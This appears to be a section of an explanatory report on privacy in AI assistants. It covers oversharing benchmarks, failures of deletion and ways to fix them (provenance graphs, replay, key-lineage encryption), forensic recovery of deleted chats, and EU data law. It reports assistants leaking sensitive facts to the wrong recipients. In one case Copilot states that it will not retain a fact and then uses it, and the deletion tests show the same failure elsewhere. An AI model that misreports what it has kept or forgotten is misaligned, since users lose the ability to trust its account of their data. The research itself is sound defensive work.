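AI assistants can do some tasks almost as well with a rough description of the user as with a detailed one. *Puda* tested this with travel planning. Eight participants played 20 fictional residents of Japan, each of whom visited 50 to 110 web pages on subjects such as golf or K-pop. The software produced three versions of each browsing history. The most detailed listed the pages with summaries, the second contained keywords, and the third contained only categories from a fixed list. An AI travel agent then suggested destinations, and a language model scored them out of five for novelty, sound reasoning and fit with the person's tastes.

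| What the travel agent received | Average score | Share of the gain from browsing data |
|---|---|---|
| No personal data | 2.28 | – |
| Profile only | 3.30 | 0% |
| Profile and categories, from a list of 26 | 3.73 | 42% |
| Profile and categories, from a list of 256 | 3.96 | 65% |
| Profile and categories, from a list of 810 | 4.20 | 88% |
| Profile and keywords (best setting) | 4.27 | 95% |
| Profile and detailed browsing history | 4.32 | 100% |

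The paper's headline figure is 97.2%, the share of the detailed history's score that the finest categories kept. This understates the loss, because a profile alone already scored 3.30. The last column counts only the improvement over the profile alone, and the finest categories kept 88% of it. Keywords kept more, but they can include the name of an illness or a place.

The scores are rough, because the scoring model's ratings correlated only moderately with those of human raters, at about 0.5. The model also had access to the detailed history, which may have biased its scores towards plans based on that history.

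The privacy gain was also smaller than it appears. The profile contained the user's name, address and date of birth, so even the coarsest categories were linked to their identity. A cloud model, GPT-5 nano, read the detailed history to choose the categories. The developers used it as a stand-in for a future local model, but until such a model exists, this step exposes the whole history to an AI company.

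Categories suit travel planning because a rough idea of someone's tastes is enough. They would not help with the clinic visit, since the receptionist needs the exact insurance number and does not need even a vague version of the therapy notes.

### How often assistants overshare

Benchmarks measure how well models choose what to share when they can see everything. PrivacyLens gives an agent a task and the results of its searches through mail, calendars and other tools, then checks whether its final action reveals anything marked as sensitive.

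*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests long-term memory using ten fictional people, each with about 147 remembered facts. The researchers put all of a person's facts in the prompt and asked the model to write messages to recipients such as a landlord, a doctor or a bank. On average, a task required about seven of the facts, and about 84 were inappropriate to share. GPT-5 labelled the facts by playing people with three different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed.

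The benchmark's violation rate is the share of facts that a model ever reveals in a task where it should not. This rate rises with use. If a fact has probability p of appearing in one message, the probability that it appears in at least one of n messages is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A fact with a 5% chance of appearing in each message has a 23% chance of appearing at least once in five messages. GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when it wrote five versions of every message. A person normally sends one version, so 9.6% is closer to what a user would experience. One model mentioned a new dose of blood pressure medicine in a letter explaining a change in finances to a university's aid office.

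Tamber and colleagues ran both benchmarks on newer models and added their own test of 200 situations, in which two AI judges scored the answers with the help of human annotations.

| Model | PrivacyLens: actions that leak | CIMemories: violation rate | CIMemories: necessary facts included | PrivacyAlign: answers that leak, without and with a privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39.8% | 2.6% | 46.3% | 23.3%, 14.5% |
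| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.1% | 16.7% | 60.1% | 41.4%, 30.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 34.1%, 22.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small open model | 54.0% | 51.0% | 44.4% | 63.0%, 62.9% |

The first two columns differ so much partly because PrivacyLens counts a whole action as a leak if it reveals one sensitive item, whereas CIMemories counts individual facts. GPT-5.5 also had an advantage on CIMemories because Tamber and colleagues used it to recreate the unpublished labels. Even so, it left out more than half the facts it had labelled necessary.

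Some of the labels are doubtful. PrivacyLens marks a patient's available dates and her questions for the doctor as sensitive in an email to a fertility clinic, although the clinic needs them for the consultation. An assistant could score better by leaving these details out and so failing at its task. The recreated CIMemories labels make the opposite mistake, marking an applicant's therapy attendance as information a university admissions committee needs.

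PrivacyAlign is better founded because people judged what was sensitive. But it includes only situations in which a model had already leaked something, so its leak rates do not apply to everyday use either. The results are still useful for comparing models, and they show that adding one instruction reduces leaks in the leading models without eliminating them.

Gupta and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 265 workplace tasks such as scheduling and hospital discharge, and strongly instructed every model to protect privacy. When a single agent could see all the data, GPT-6 Astra shared 19.3% of the facts that were inappropriate to share in at least one of three attempts, and Claude Fable 5.1 shared 40.3%. Fable completed more of the tasks correctly (83.3%, compared with 76.3% for Astra).

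In their results, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never shared personal facts unrelated to the task (0.2%), but it shared 35.7% of the private details attached to something it needed and 42.9% of the facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision. An assistant booking the clinic visit is therefore unlikely to mention the user's salary. It is more likely to reveal the therapy notes, because they are health information and the message is about health.

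### Can filters or training fix this?

A second model can check the draft and remove what the recipient does not need. In *Privacy in Action* (2025), a filter called PrivacyChecker reduced GPT-4o's leaks on PrivacyLens from 33.1% to 8.3%, with little loss of helpfulness. When Gupta and colleagues applied the same filter to GPT-5.6 Sol, inappropriate sharing fell from 24.8% to about 6%, but the share of necessary facts that the system gathered also fell, from 97.0% to 77.9%. For the clinic visit, the message might omit the insurance number, which the user would then have to send separately. That extra step is reasonable for protecting therapy notes but annoying for a dinner reservation, so the strength of the filter should depend on the task.

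Training can improve a model's judgment about what to share. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a method that kept a small model's violation rate on CIMemories below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the untrained model. Other training can undo such gains. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that a model trained to be more helpful may start adding stored details where they do not belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. An assistant that has passed a privacy test may therefore need to be tested again after an update.

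### What the choice of design changes

With a user-governed store, the user can set one rule, such as "ask me before sharing anything about therapy", and apply it to every assistant. If assistants connect through a common method such as the Human Context Protocol, one log can also record what each of them reads. With service silos, the user has to set the rule separately for the health service, the calendar that lists the therapist's appointments and the mailbox that contains the invoices, and missing one of them is enough to reveal the therapy. But a mistake in the single rule affects every assistant.

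Silos have the advantage of limiting what any one program can combine. Gupta and colleagues provide the closest test. They compared one agent that saw everything with groups of agents that each held one employee's data and had to ask one another for the rest. In one arrangement all messages went through a coordinator, and in the other the agents contacted each other directly. These are averages for eight models:

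| Arrangement | Inappropriate facts shared | Necessary facts gathered | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the data | 36.8% | 96.0% | 71.9% |
| Separate agents with a coordinator | 26.4% | 70.0% | 48.9% |
| Separate agents in direct contact | 19.0% | 56.9% | 53.4% |

Dividing the data roughly halved inappropriate sharing, but the agents also gathered about 40% fewer of the facts they needed, so most of the privacy gain came from sharing less overall. Claude Fable 5.1 did better than average. When separate agents communicated directly, it shared 11.4% of the inappropriate facts and still completed 71.1% of the tasks.

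The agents in this test represented colleagues, not one person's mail and calendar services, so the figures apply only loosely to silos. The benefit also came from restricting what each agent could see, so the comparison does not favour storing data in silos. A single store could do the same by giving a separate agent access to the calendar alone and letting it answer only whether the user is free on Thursday. Ordinary silos lose this benefit when one assistant can see all their records together.

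A store that several people share can also reveal facts to the wrong person. When Gupta et al. gave GPT-5.6 Sol's agents a shared memory as well as private ones, the rate at which facts reached the wrong colleagues rose from 15–28%, depending on the privacy instruction, to 36–50%. A family that keeps one store for everyone could have the same problem with a teenager's health records.

Device-only designs must use small models to select and redact information, and the small models that Tamber and colleagues tested leaked more than the leading models. Special training reduced the leak rate of one small model, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, from 56.1% to 28.6%, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the model left out relevant information in 51.2% of its answers, compared with 17.3% for Sonnet. An attested cloud could run a stronger model as the router. Attestation could prove that the label checker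 was running, but not that the router had chosen the right facts.

No design controls what recipients do with the information they receive, so they can combine messages that were harmless separately. If a clinic learns in March that the user is never free on Tuesday mornings, and in May that they take an antidepressant, it may guess that they see a therapist. A single log could show the user everything the clinic had received before the assistant sent the second message, but separate logs at the calendar and health services would not.

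## Deleting data when the assistant has written copies of it

An assistant with no record of the friend's asthma cannot tell a receptionist about it. Suppose the user decides after the clinic visit to delete what the friend said on Monday. By then the assistant has written its own copies. In Chung and Badhe's example, a meeting note on a device can leave behind a text snippet, an embedding, a summary, an inferred fact, a tool's cached result and log entries. Deleting the note leaves all of these in place unless the software has tracked where they came from.

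### Four meanings of deletion

"Deleted" can mean four different things, and a product may achieve one without the others.

| Meaning | What has to be true | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the user | The record no longer appears in the chat list or on the memory page | Someone looking through the app |
| Unavailable to the assistant | No later prompt can contain the record or anything derived from it | The assistant repeating the fact in an answer or an email |
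| Unrecoverable from storage | Nobody can read the record, even with every disk, backup and remaining key | A thief, an employee or a later demand for the data |
| Without influence on a trained model | The model behaves as if its training had never included the record | The fact turning up in a later model's answers |

A company could delete every stored copy of a user's chats and still run a model it had trained on them. It could also keep a record out of all future prompts while the text remains in a backup for months.

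Users can directly observe only that a record is hidden, not whether it has been deleted. Some also misunderstand the basic controls. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that some participants assumed that sending a chatbot the word "Delete" would remove their data.

The memory page can also omit much of what an assistant has kept, and users cannot select a record for deletion if the product does not display it. Jarin and colleagues gave assistants facts about invented people, then deleted the chats but left the memory feature on. ChatGPT's memory page then listed 39.8% of the kinds of fact they had supplied, but ChatGPT's answers to direct questions about each kind revealed 71.1%. Gemini's visible memory listed none, but Gemini's answers revealed 30.1%.

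### What the products let users delete

The table compares the controls of four assistants in the second half of 2026. The details for ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini come from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026).

| Assistant | What the user can delete | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Whole conversations; information in the memory summary | The fact in the original chat, if the user removes it only from the summary |
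| Copilot | Whole conversations; single facts under "Saved memories" | The fact in the original chat, if the user removes only the saved memory |
| Gemini | Whole conversations; single prompts | Later replies that made use of the deleted prompt |
| Siri, for facts it finds in the user's apps | The original message, mail or calendar entry, in the app that holds it | Backups, and the copies that other people have |

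ChatGPT does not let users delete a single message from a conversation. Someone who mentioned a friend's illness in a long chat about travel plans has to delete the whole chat or leave that message in place. Gemini's control is more precise, but users have to find every related message themselves.

Siri is different because it searches messages and mail where they are already stored, and Apple designed its cloud servers to discard each request. Deleting the original should therefore remove most of the data.

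Ohrimenko tried the other three products in August 2026. She told ChatGPT a fact and then asked it to forget what she had said, but the fact reappeared in the next exchange. With Copilot, she also removed the fact from "Saved memories", and Copilot replied that it would not retain the information. Copilot then referred to the fact anyway, because it was still in the chat history.

In the Gemini test, the user said "I live in Paris" and asked about a nearby river, swimming and museums. The user then deleted the messages that contained "Paris" and the answer that named the river, but replies about swimming in the Seine and visiting the Louvre remained. When the user asked for help with a job application, Gemini wrote "my preferred location is Paris". The test took place outside France, so Gemini could not have got the city from the user's location.

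These are single demonstrations, so they show that deletion can fail but not how often it does. Jarin and colleagues measured the failure rate by deleting all chats and memories, waiting 48 hours and questioning the assistants again. Averaged over their tests, ChatGPT still disclosed the fact in 17.8% of answers, the companion app Replika in 15.4%, Copilot in 10.4%, Gemini in 3.7% and Claude in 2.1%.

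The rates include any correct guesses. The researchers chose unusual values to make guessing hard, but some of the leaked facts, such as relationship status, have only a few possible answers. Copilot's results also varied strangely with where the facts came from. For facts from ordinary conversation, it answered 23.8% of direct questions correctly after full deletion, barely below the 24.8% when only the chats were deleted. For facts from pasted documents, the rate after deletion was 1.9%. The audit covered only free accounts and two invented people, so it is better evidence that deletion is unreliable than of how the five products rank.

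### Finding everything that depends on a message

The Paris test failed because deleting the messages that state a fact leaves behind the replies that rely on it. Ohrimenko's remedy starts from the list of messages in each prompt, which the software can determine with certainty. Any message in the prompt may have influenced the reply, and a message outside the prompt could have done so only through one that was in it.

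She defines the dependence set of a message m, written Dep(m), as m itself plus every reply that m could have influenced in this way. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the replies whose prompts contained m, then:

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(r₁) ∪ Dep(r₂) ∪ …

Consider an eight-message conversation in which the user writes the odd-numbered messages and the assistant writes the even-numbered ones. Message 1 is "I live in Paris", and message 2 confirms it. Suppose the software builds each prompt from only the messages it considers relevant:

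| Reply | Messages in its prompt |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 and 3 |
| 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 1 and 7 |

Message 1 was in the prompts for replies 2, 4 and 8, and none of those replies went into a later prompt. So Dep(1) = {1, 2, 4, 8}. Deleting these four messages removes the statement and the replies that reveal the city indirectly. Reply 6 stays because the assistant wrote it without seeing message 1.

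Most assistants put the whole conversation into every prompt, so a rule that deletes every reply whose prompt contained an early remark would delete all later replies. Limiting the prompt to the last few messages doesn't help. If message 1 mentions a city, reply 4 can repeat it, and reply 8 can copy it from reply 4 long after message 1 has dropped out of the prompt.

Ohrimenko therefore built DeLLM, a program that sits between the user and the model. For each request, it retrieves at most five earlier messages, chosen by the similarity of their embeddings, and starts a new session with the model. It keeps a provenance graph, with an arrow from each message to the reply it helped produce. To delete a message, DeLLM follows the arrows from that message and removes everything it reaches.

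DeLLM was tested on 100 invented people, each described in ten statements, and one fact about each person was deleted. DeLLM answered every question about those facts correctly before the deletion and 2.5% correctly afterwards. The same models with no memory guessed 1% to 1.7% correctly. DeLLM still answered questions about the remaining facts. An ordinary assistant told to honour removal requests still answered 96% to 98.5% of the questions about "removed" facts, but this is a weak comparison because nothing enforced the instruction.

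Deleting by similarity is a more serious alternative. Without using a graph, the software removes every message whose embedding is close enough to the user's deletion request. On 20 of the invented people, this matched DeLLM's deletion rate only when the threshold was so loose that the assistant could then answer just 25.8% of the questions about facts the user wanted to keep.

Short prompts can reduce accuracy. On 100 conversations between pairs of people, DeLLM with GPT-4.1 nano answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 84% when the model was given the full history. On a longer collection of facts, DeLLM scored 89% and the model with the full history scored 68%, probably because DeLLM's prompts contained less irrelevant text.

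The graph misses facts that the user repeated, because it records only what the assistant derived. "I usually run next to the Seine" is the user's own message, so no arrow leads to it from "I live in Paris". *MemCut* (2026) found that after the message that disclosed a fact was deleted, between 85% and 99% of facts were still recoverable from what remained in memory. Searching for related messages and deleting ten more reduced this only to 48–86%. Ohrimenko suggests that the software should show the user everything it proposes to delete, and why, before it acts. That would also help when one message contains two facts. If the friend named the clinic and mentioned her asthma in the same message, deleting the message to remove the asthma also loses the clinic, unless the software stores each sentence separately.

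Few systems keep the records needed to do any of this. *Lightfoot* (2026) reviewed the code of 17 open-source programs that organise documents into a graph for retrieval. Five let the user delete a document, and none tested whether the remaining graph matched one built without that document.

### Deletion while the agent is still working

Besides its stored messages, an assistant in the middle of a task has a plan, perhaps a summary of earlier steps, and a key-value cache, which contains the model's intermediate calculations for text it has already processed. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone withdraws a fact at that point.

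Researchers put a fact into an agent's memory or into the result of a tool, let the agent work with it, and then deleted the stored record. The agent still leaked the fact in 86%, 100% and 97% of cases in three sets of tasks, exactly the same rates as with no deletion. The fact remained in the agent's answers, summaries, plans and cache.

Telling the agent to forget the fact seemed to work better, but the agent could still be made to reveal it. Leaks fell to zero on one of the three task sets, but the question in that set never called for the fact. When the researchers tried six different prompts, at least one extracted the fact every time in all three sets. One successful prompt asked the agent what it had been told to forget.

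A fact can also affect behaviour without appearing in any answer. In another test, the user withdrew an earlier wish to avoid a company, and the agent had to choose between that company and a similar one. An agent that had never seen the wish avoided the company 32% of the time. After the researchers removed the original message but left the agent's own notes, it avoided the company 80% of the time and never gave the reason, so searching its output for the deleted words would not have revealed the problem.

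The method that worked, replay, returns the agent to its state just before the fact arrived, removes the fact and runs the later steps again. If a session has T steps and the fact arrived at step τ, replay takes T − τ + 1 steps. For a fact that arrived at step 31 of 40, the agent repeats 10 steps instead of 40. In the tests, replay matched the result of a complete restart with about a ninth of the computation.

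Replay cannot recall an email the agent has already sent. It also assumes that the user would have typed the same later messages anyway. The researchers used small open models and kept the session running after the deletion, which is the hardest case. Starting a new session would clear the cache and the plan, but not a summary the agent had saved. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) measured that remaining risk. After the source records were deleted, one direct question recovered about two-thirds of the facts from a layered memory and none from a flat one.

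### One key for a memory and all its descendants

A record can stay on disk even if it never appears in another prompt. Databases of embeddings usually just mark an entry as deleted and stop returning it in searches. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) read the underlying files of three such databases and recovered embeddings that had been marked as deleted. In one test on face embeddings, they identified the right person up to 99% of the time.

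Overwriting every copy is difficult when some are in old backups. Cryptographic erasure instead keeps the data encrypted and destroys the key, which makes all the encrypted copies unreadable. Chakraborttii and colleagues encrypted the embeddings and discarded the key on deletion, which cut the recovery of personal details to zero in their tests. But if each record has its own key, destroying the key to a transcript does not erase a summary that the model wrote from it.

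Linera, a system that Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) describe in *Forget the Lineage*, makes the key to each memory depend on the keys to its parents. The parents are everything the model had in its prompt when it wrote the memory. An original message s has the key:

k(s) = F(S, s)

Here S is the store's master secret, and F is a function that turns the secret and the message's label into a key. A memory d with parents a and b has the key:

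k(d) = H(k(a), k(b), F(S, d))

Nobody can reverse H or calculate its output without all of its inputs. Suppose a is the passage about the friend's asthma, b is the passage about the clinic, d is a summary of Monday, and w is a weekly profile that the model wrote from d. When the user deletes a, Linera changes the master secret so that it can no longer produce k(a). Without k(a) nobody can calculate k(d), and without k(d) nobody can calculate k(w). The summary and profile become unreadable everywhere, including in last month's backup, so Linera doesn't have to look for them.

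The store must remove one key from the master secret and keep all the others, so it derives the keys from a tree of random-looking numbers called seeds. Hashing the top seed in two different ways gives two seeds, hashing each of those gives four, and the bottom row supplies the keys. In a tiny tree with keys 00, 01, 10 and 11, the store destroys key 01 by erasing the top seed, the left-hand seed below it and key 01 itself. It keeps key 00 and the right-hand seed, and can still use that seed to calculate 10 and 11. Since nobody can run a hash backwards, what remains doesn't reveal 01. Linera's real tree has 32 levels, so each deletion adds at most 32 seeds to the secret.

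Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets, such as a new door code, in ten long conversations. A language model with seven billion parameters wrote summaries of the conversations and lists of facts from them. The researchers then deleted the messages containing the secrets and played an attacker who had every file and all the current keys.

| Deletion method | Secrets recovered, out of 71 |
|---|---|
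| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| A separate key for each record | 67 |
| Linera, counting only the three most similar items in the prompt as parents | 13 |
| Linera, counting everything in the prompt as a parent | 0 |

"Recovered" includes cases in which the attacker learned only the topic, for example that there was a door code. With separate keys, the attacker could read the exact secret in 60 of the 67 cases. In all 13 cases in the third row, the attacker learned only the topic. These cases show that guessing which parts of a prompt mattered is risky, because the model had used messages that the guess left out.

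### What complete deletion costs

Linera also destroys memories that had nothing to do with the secret, if the model wrote them with the secret in view. The loss depends on f, the number of original messages behind a memory. If the user deletes a random fraction p of all messages, each message survives with probability 1 − p, and the memory survives only if all f of them do:

chance of survival ≈ (1 − p)ᶠ

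If p = 1% and f = 4, a memory's chance of survival is 0.99⁴ ≈ 96.1%, so the store loses about 3.9% of its memories. If f rises to 100, the chance falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 36.6%, and the store loses about 63.4%.

The measured losses fit the formula well. When the model wrote each memory from a window of four messages, deleting 1% of messages erased 3.8% of memories. When it summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, the loss was 73.0%. Those summaries depended on an average of 181.5 original messages, which explains why the loss was higher than in the example with 100. The formula predicts 77.2% when the variation in f between memories is included.

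Short windows are therefore much easier to delete from, and they also gave better answers in these tests. Before any deletion, the model scored 31.8 with four-message windows and 27.8 with session summaries on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answers. This may be because a small model drops details when it condenses a long session, so a leading model might not show the same advantage.

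The store can also rebuild lost memories by having the model write new ones from the surviving messages. After a 1% deletion, the score for session summaries fell from 27.8 to 13.8, and rebuilding raised it to 27.9. That meant rewriting 169 sessions, which took 19 minutes on one graphics chip. In the clinic example, the assistant would write a new summary of Monday that included the clinic and left out the asthma.

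Existing memory software handles this kind of deletion badly. Ameur and colleagues found that the delete command in mem0, an open-source memory program, copies the old text into a history file. After they asked it to delete everything about three secrets, all three were still on the disk. When they connected mem0 to Linera, deletion removed the secrets but also 10 of the 11 memories, because mem0 gives the model the last ten messages each time it writes something.

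Linera's guarantee holds only once every copy of the old master secret is gone. This conflicts with keeping a recovery copy in case a device is lost. A recovery code that the user wrote down in January could unlock January's backup, including everything they have deleted since. To avoid this, the user would have to replace the recovery copy after each important deletion. Linera also leaves the pattern of links between memories readable, so a thief can tell that a deleted message had, say, five descendants.

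### Deleted chats on a phone

With a local assistant, no provider has a copy of the chat, but the phone may still hold one after the user deletes it. Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues built ORISA, a tool to help police recover deleted conversations from apps that run a language model on an Android phone (*Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*).

Deleting a chat in these apps removes it from the screen and from the phone's storage. The app's working memory still contains the key-value cache and the text in the numerical form the model uses, but the app no longer tracks where they are. ORISA finds both, loads them into a new session with the same model, and lets an investigator continue the deleted conversation by asking questions.

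The researchers tested ten apps with three models and two context-window settings, for a total of 60 configurations. In each, they gave the model a list of invented project details, deleted the chat and copied the app's memory. ORISA recovered all the text that had been in the context window and some older text that the model could no longer use. In one ChatterUI configuration, the revived session listed 26 of the 100 details, although only 14 of them had still been in the context window before the deletion. The average over all configurations was 46 out of 94.

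These windows held only 256 or 512 tokens (a few hundred words at most). Since ORISA recovered everything inside the window, it could recover far more from an app with a window of a more usual size. But the app must still be running when the investigator gets the phone, and copying its memory takes special access that an ordinary thief is unlikely to have. App developers could prevent this recovery by overwriting the memory whenever the user deletes a chat.

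### Removing data from a trained model

If a provider has trained a model on the user's chats, none of these methods deletes the copy in the weights. The sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without the data. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, defines exact unlearning as a procedure that produces models statistically indistinguishable from ones retrained without the data. Retraining a large model after every deletion request is far too expensive, but some methods reduce the cost by retraining only part of the model.

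Approximate methods adjust the existing weights. One common approach reverses the usual training step on the data to be forgotten, which makes the model worse at predicting it, and trains normally on other data to preserve the model's abilities. It is hard to tell whether the information is gone or the model has only stopped giving it. The model may refuse to answer in either case, and Ohrimenko cites studies that extracted supposedly forgotten data after approximate unlearning. The survey concludes that testing a model alone can't show that information has been removed from a whole system, because an outside memory or a later update can bring it back.

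It is safer to keep personal facts out of the weights from the start. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) examined models that look facts up in a database instead of learning them. After the researchers deleted a fact from the database, almost all of the remaining correct answers came from similar entries still in the database rather than from the weights. Users of current assistants can do something similar by switching off training on their chats before they say anything they might want to delete.

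### Which design makes deletion easiest to check?

The six-prompt test on agents showed that asking an assistant about a deleted fact can reveal a failed deletion but can't prove that the fact is gone. Better evidence of deletion comes from a complete record of what the software derived from the fact, and from control over the keys.

When a provider holds the assistant's memory, one company has all the copies and could trace them with a single provenance graph. It could also adopt Linera, but the user would have to trust that the company had destroyed the old master secret, and an order to preserve data might forbid it from doing so.

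Deletion is harder to check in service silos. The user has to delete the referral letter from the mail service, the appointment from the calendar and the medicine from the health service, and then whatever the assistant saved from all three. Each service can trace copies only within its own system, so nobody has a graph of all the copies.

A device-only design keeps every copy on machines the user owns, and erasing a device's keys destroys all the copies on it at once. Deleting a single fact is harder, because its copies may be spread over several apps, a search index and another device that is switched off. ORISA's results show that using an app's delete button is poor evidence that the data is gone.

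With an attested cloud, outsiders can inspect the deletion code and the user's phone can confirm that the server is running it. If the server keeps nothing between requests, there is little to delete. If it has a long-term memory, the provider could secretly keep old encrypted copies, so deletion depends on destroying keys that only the user's devices hold.

Deletion is easiest to check in a user-governed store, provided that the keys are on the user's devices and the store records the sources of every entry. The Stanford design already links entries to their sources, so a user could see everything derived from the friend's remark, then destroy one key to delete it. To avoid mem0's mistake, the store's permanent log must record that an entry existed without keeping its text. If a host holds the keys, the user has to trust a company's word that the data is gone.

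This advantage does not extend to passages that an assistant has already fetched from the store. The user can check those copies only if the assistant runs on the device or in an attested enclave that discards them.

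## Legal responsibility and compelled access

Whoever holds the copies and the keys can delete a memory, but the law determines when they must delete it, when they may refuse and when a court can forbid deletion. In the European Union, most of these duties fall on the "controller" of the data, a legal role whose holder may have no technical control over the data.

### Who is the controller?

The GDPR defines a controller as the person or body that "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means of the processing" (quoted in Ducuing, 2025, *The Data Control without Controllership Conundrum*). A company that handles data only on a controller's instructions is a processor. The controller must have a legal ground for using the data, inform people, answer their requests and keep the data secure.

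An assistant cannot be a controller, because software is neither a person nor an organisation. Guidance from Spain's data protection authority, described in Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, gives the example of an agent that notices a trip in an employee's calendar and books the transport and accommodation. The agent acts on its own, but its searches and bookings still count as processing, so a person or organisation must be responsible for them. To identify who is responsible, Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* starts with the question of who determined the purposes and means of the processing. In the clinic example, the user chose the purpose of booking a visit, but the provider designed the assistant to save a memory about the cough afterwards, which probably makes the provider the controller of that memory.

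The table applies the definition to the five designs. These are interpretations, not court rulings.

| Design | Likely controller | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-held memory | The provider | If an employer supplies the assistant to its staff, the employer may be the controller and the provider its processor |
| Service silos | Each service for its own records; the assistant's provider for what it fetches and keeps | Companies that plan a connection together may be joint controllers |
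| User-governed store | The user for the store; each app or clinic for the copies it receives | A host that chooses which apps may connect, or uses the data itself, may be a joint controller |
| Device-only design | The user | A maker that decides what the assistant collects may be a joint controller |
| Attested cloud | The provider | The provider's role shrinks if the user chooses the software in the enclave |

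A company can still be responsible for data that it has made itself unable to read. *Data subjects as data controllers* notes that the EU's highest court has accepted that parties who coordinate processing can be joint controllers without seeing the data. In 2018, for example, it held a religious community jointly responsible for notes that its members took while preaching from door to door, whether or not the community could read them.

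### The household exemption

The GDPR does not apply to a person's purely personal or household activities. Someone who keeps their own calendar and mail in a pod is probably exempt, but courts have read the exemption narrowly. The EU court refused it in 2003 to a Swedish church volunteer who had described her colleagues on a public website, and in 2014 to a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street.

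*Data subjects as data controllers* concludes that the exemption is very unlikely to protect smart-home users who rely on outside services or process data about visitors. That seems too strict for an email to a clinic, which goes to one recipient rather than the public. Smart glasses worn in the street are much closer to the homeowner's camera. If the exemption did not apply, the user would need a legal ground for storing information about the friend's asthma, and the GDPR sets stricter conditions for health data. The user would also have to tell her about the recording and answer her requests about her data, as a company would, and few people who set up a pod would expect that.

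The household exemption protects only the individual. The GDPR's preamble states that the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing, so a pod host cannot rely on the exemption. *Decentralised Data Processing* (Janssen, Cobbe and colleagues, 2020) lists responsibility and the household exemption among the unsettled legal issues for personal data stores.

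Applying the exemption broadly would leave the friend with less protection. In a device-only design, the user would be exempt and the maker would have no copy of the recording, so nobody would owe her any duties under the GDPR.

### What erasure and portability cover

People can require a controller to erase their data if, for example, it is no longer needed or they have withdrawn the consent the processing relied on. The controller must respond within a month, or three if the request is complex. Inferences about a person are personal data too, so the right to erasure covers the saved memory "User has a persistent cough" as well as the chat it came from. The controller must also tell everyone it disclosed the data to about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

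A controller can refuse if EU or national law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data for a legal claim. Exceptions also cover freedom of expression, public health and some research. The clinic, for instance, can usually keep the referral letter because it must maintain medical records.

The friend has the same right, even though she never used the assistant. A provider that can read its users' memories could search them for her name. A host without the keys could not, so she would have to ask the user, who may be exempt.

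The right to portability is narrower. A person can obtain, in a machine-readable format, the data they "provided" to a company, and have it sent directly to another company where that is technically feasible. The right applies only to automated processing based on consent or a contract, and its use must not harm other people's rights. Under EU regulators' 2017 guidance, "provided" data includes observed data, such as the heart rate recorded by a watch, but not the conclusions a company draws from it.

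The right therefore covers a user's chats better than the memory an assistant has built from them. A memory entry that repeats what the user said probably counts as data the user provided, but an inference such as "User likes Nirvana" probably does not. The user can still see the inference through the separate right of access, and can have it corrected if it is wrong. Loomba and Leong give the example of a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. A memory system might conclude that the user is no longer allergic, which would breach the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate.

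*Data Portability Revisited* argues that these rights mostly move data from one company to another and so reinforce the companies' position. It calls for people to have a right to gather their data in a secure space they control. One of its four authors co-founded Prifina, a company that builds such spaces, but the criticism is fair. A user can already download a chat history and put it in a pod, but European law does not require any assistant to read it from there.

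### Intermediaries, gatekeepers and connected devices

Three other EU laws affect who can hold an assistant's data. The Data Governance Act regulates data intermediaries, services that arrange data sharing between people or companies and those who want to use their data. Intermediaries must notify the authorities before they start, and cannot use the data for their own purposes. A pod host probably counts as an intermediary if it finds businesses to use its customers' data, but not if it only rents out storage.

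The Digital Markets Act applies to gatekeepers, very large platforms that the European Commission has designated, such as Google, Apple and Meta. A gatekeeper must give users, and companies they authorise, free and continuous access to the users' data from each designated service. It also needs users' consent before it combines personal data from a designated service with data from its other services. The Commission designated Google Search and YouTube in 2023 but decided against designating Gmail, so the access requirement does not cover Gmail mailboxes.

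The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires makers of connected devices to share with users the data their devices generate (European Commission, 2025). A user can also have the data sent to another company, though not to a gatekeeper. The law covers readings such as a device's battery level or location, but its preamble excludes content that the user records, so the glasses' audio of the friend is probably not covered.

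These laws were still in force in early December 2026, but the EU was considering changes to them under the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission proposed in November 2025. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the package would merge the Data Governance Act into the Data Act and amend the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their position on 21 October 2026. Two weeks before that agreement, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that opposing groups in the Parliament still disagreed widely. Talks between the member states and the Parliament cannot start until the Parliament has agreed its own position.

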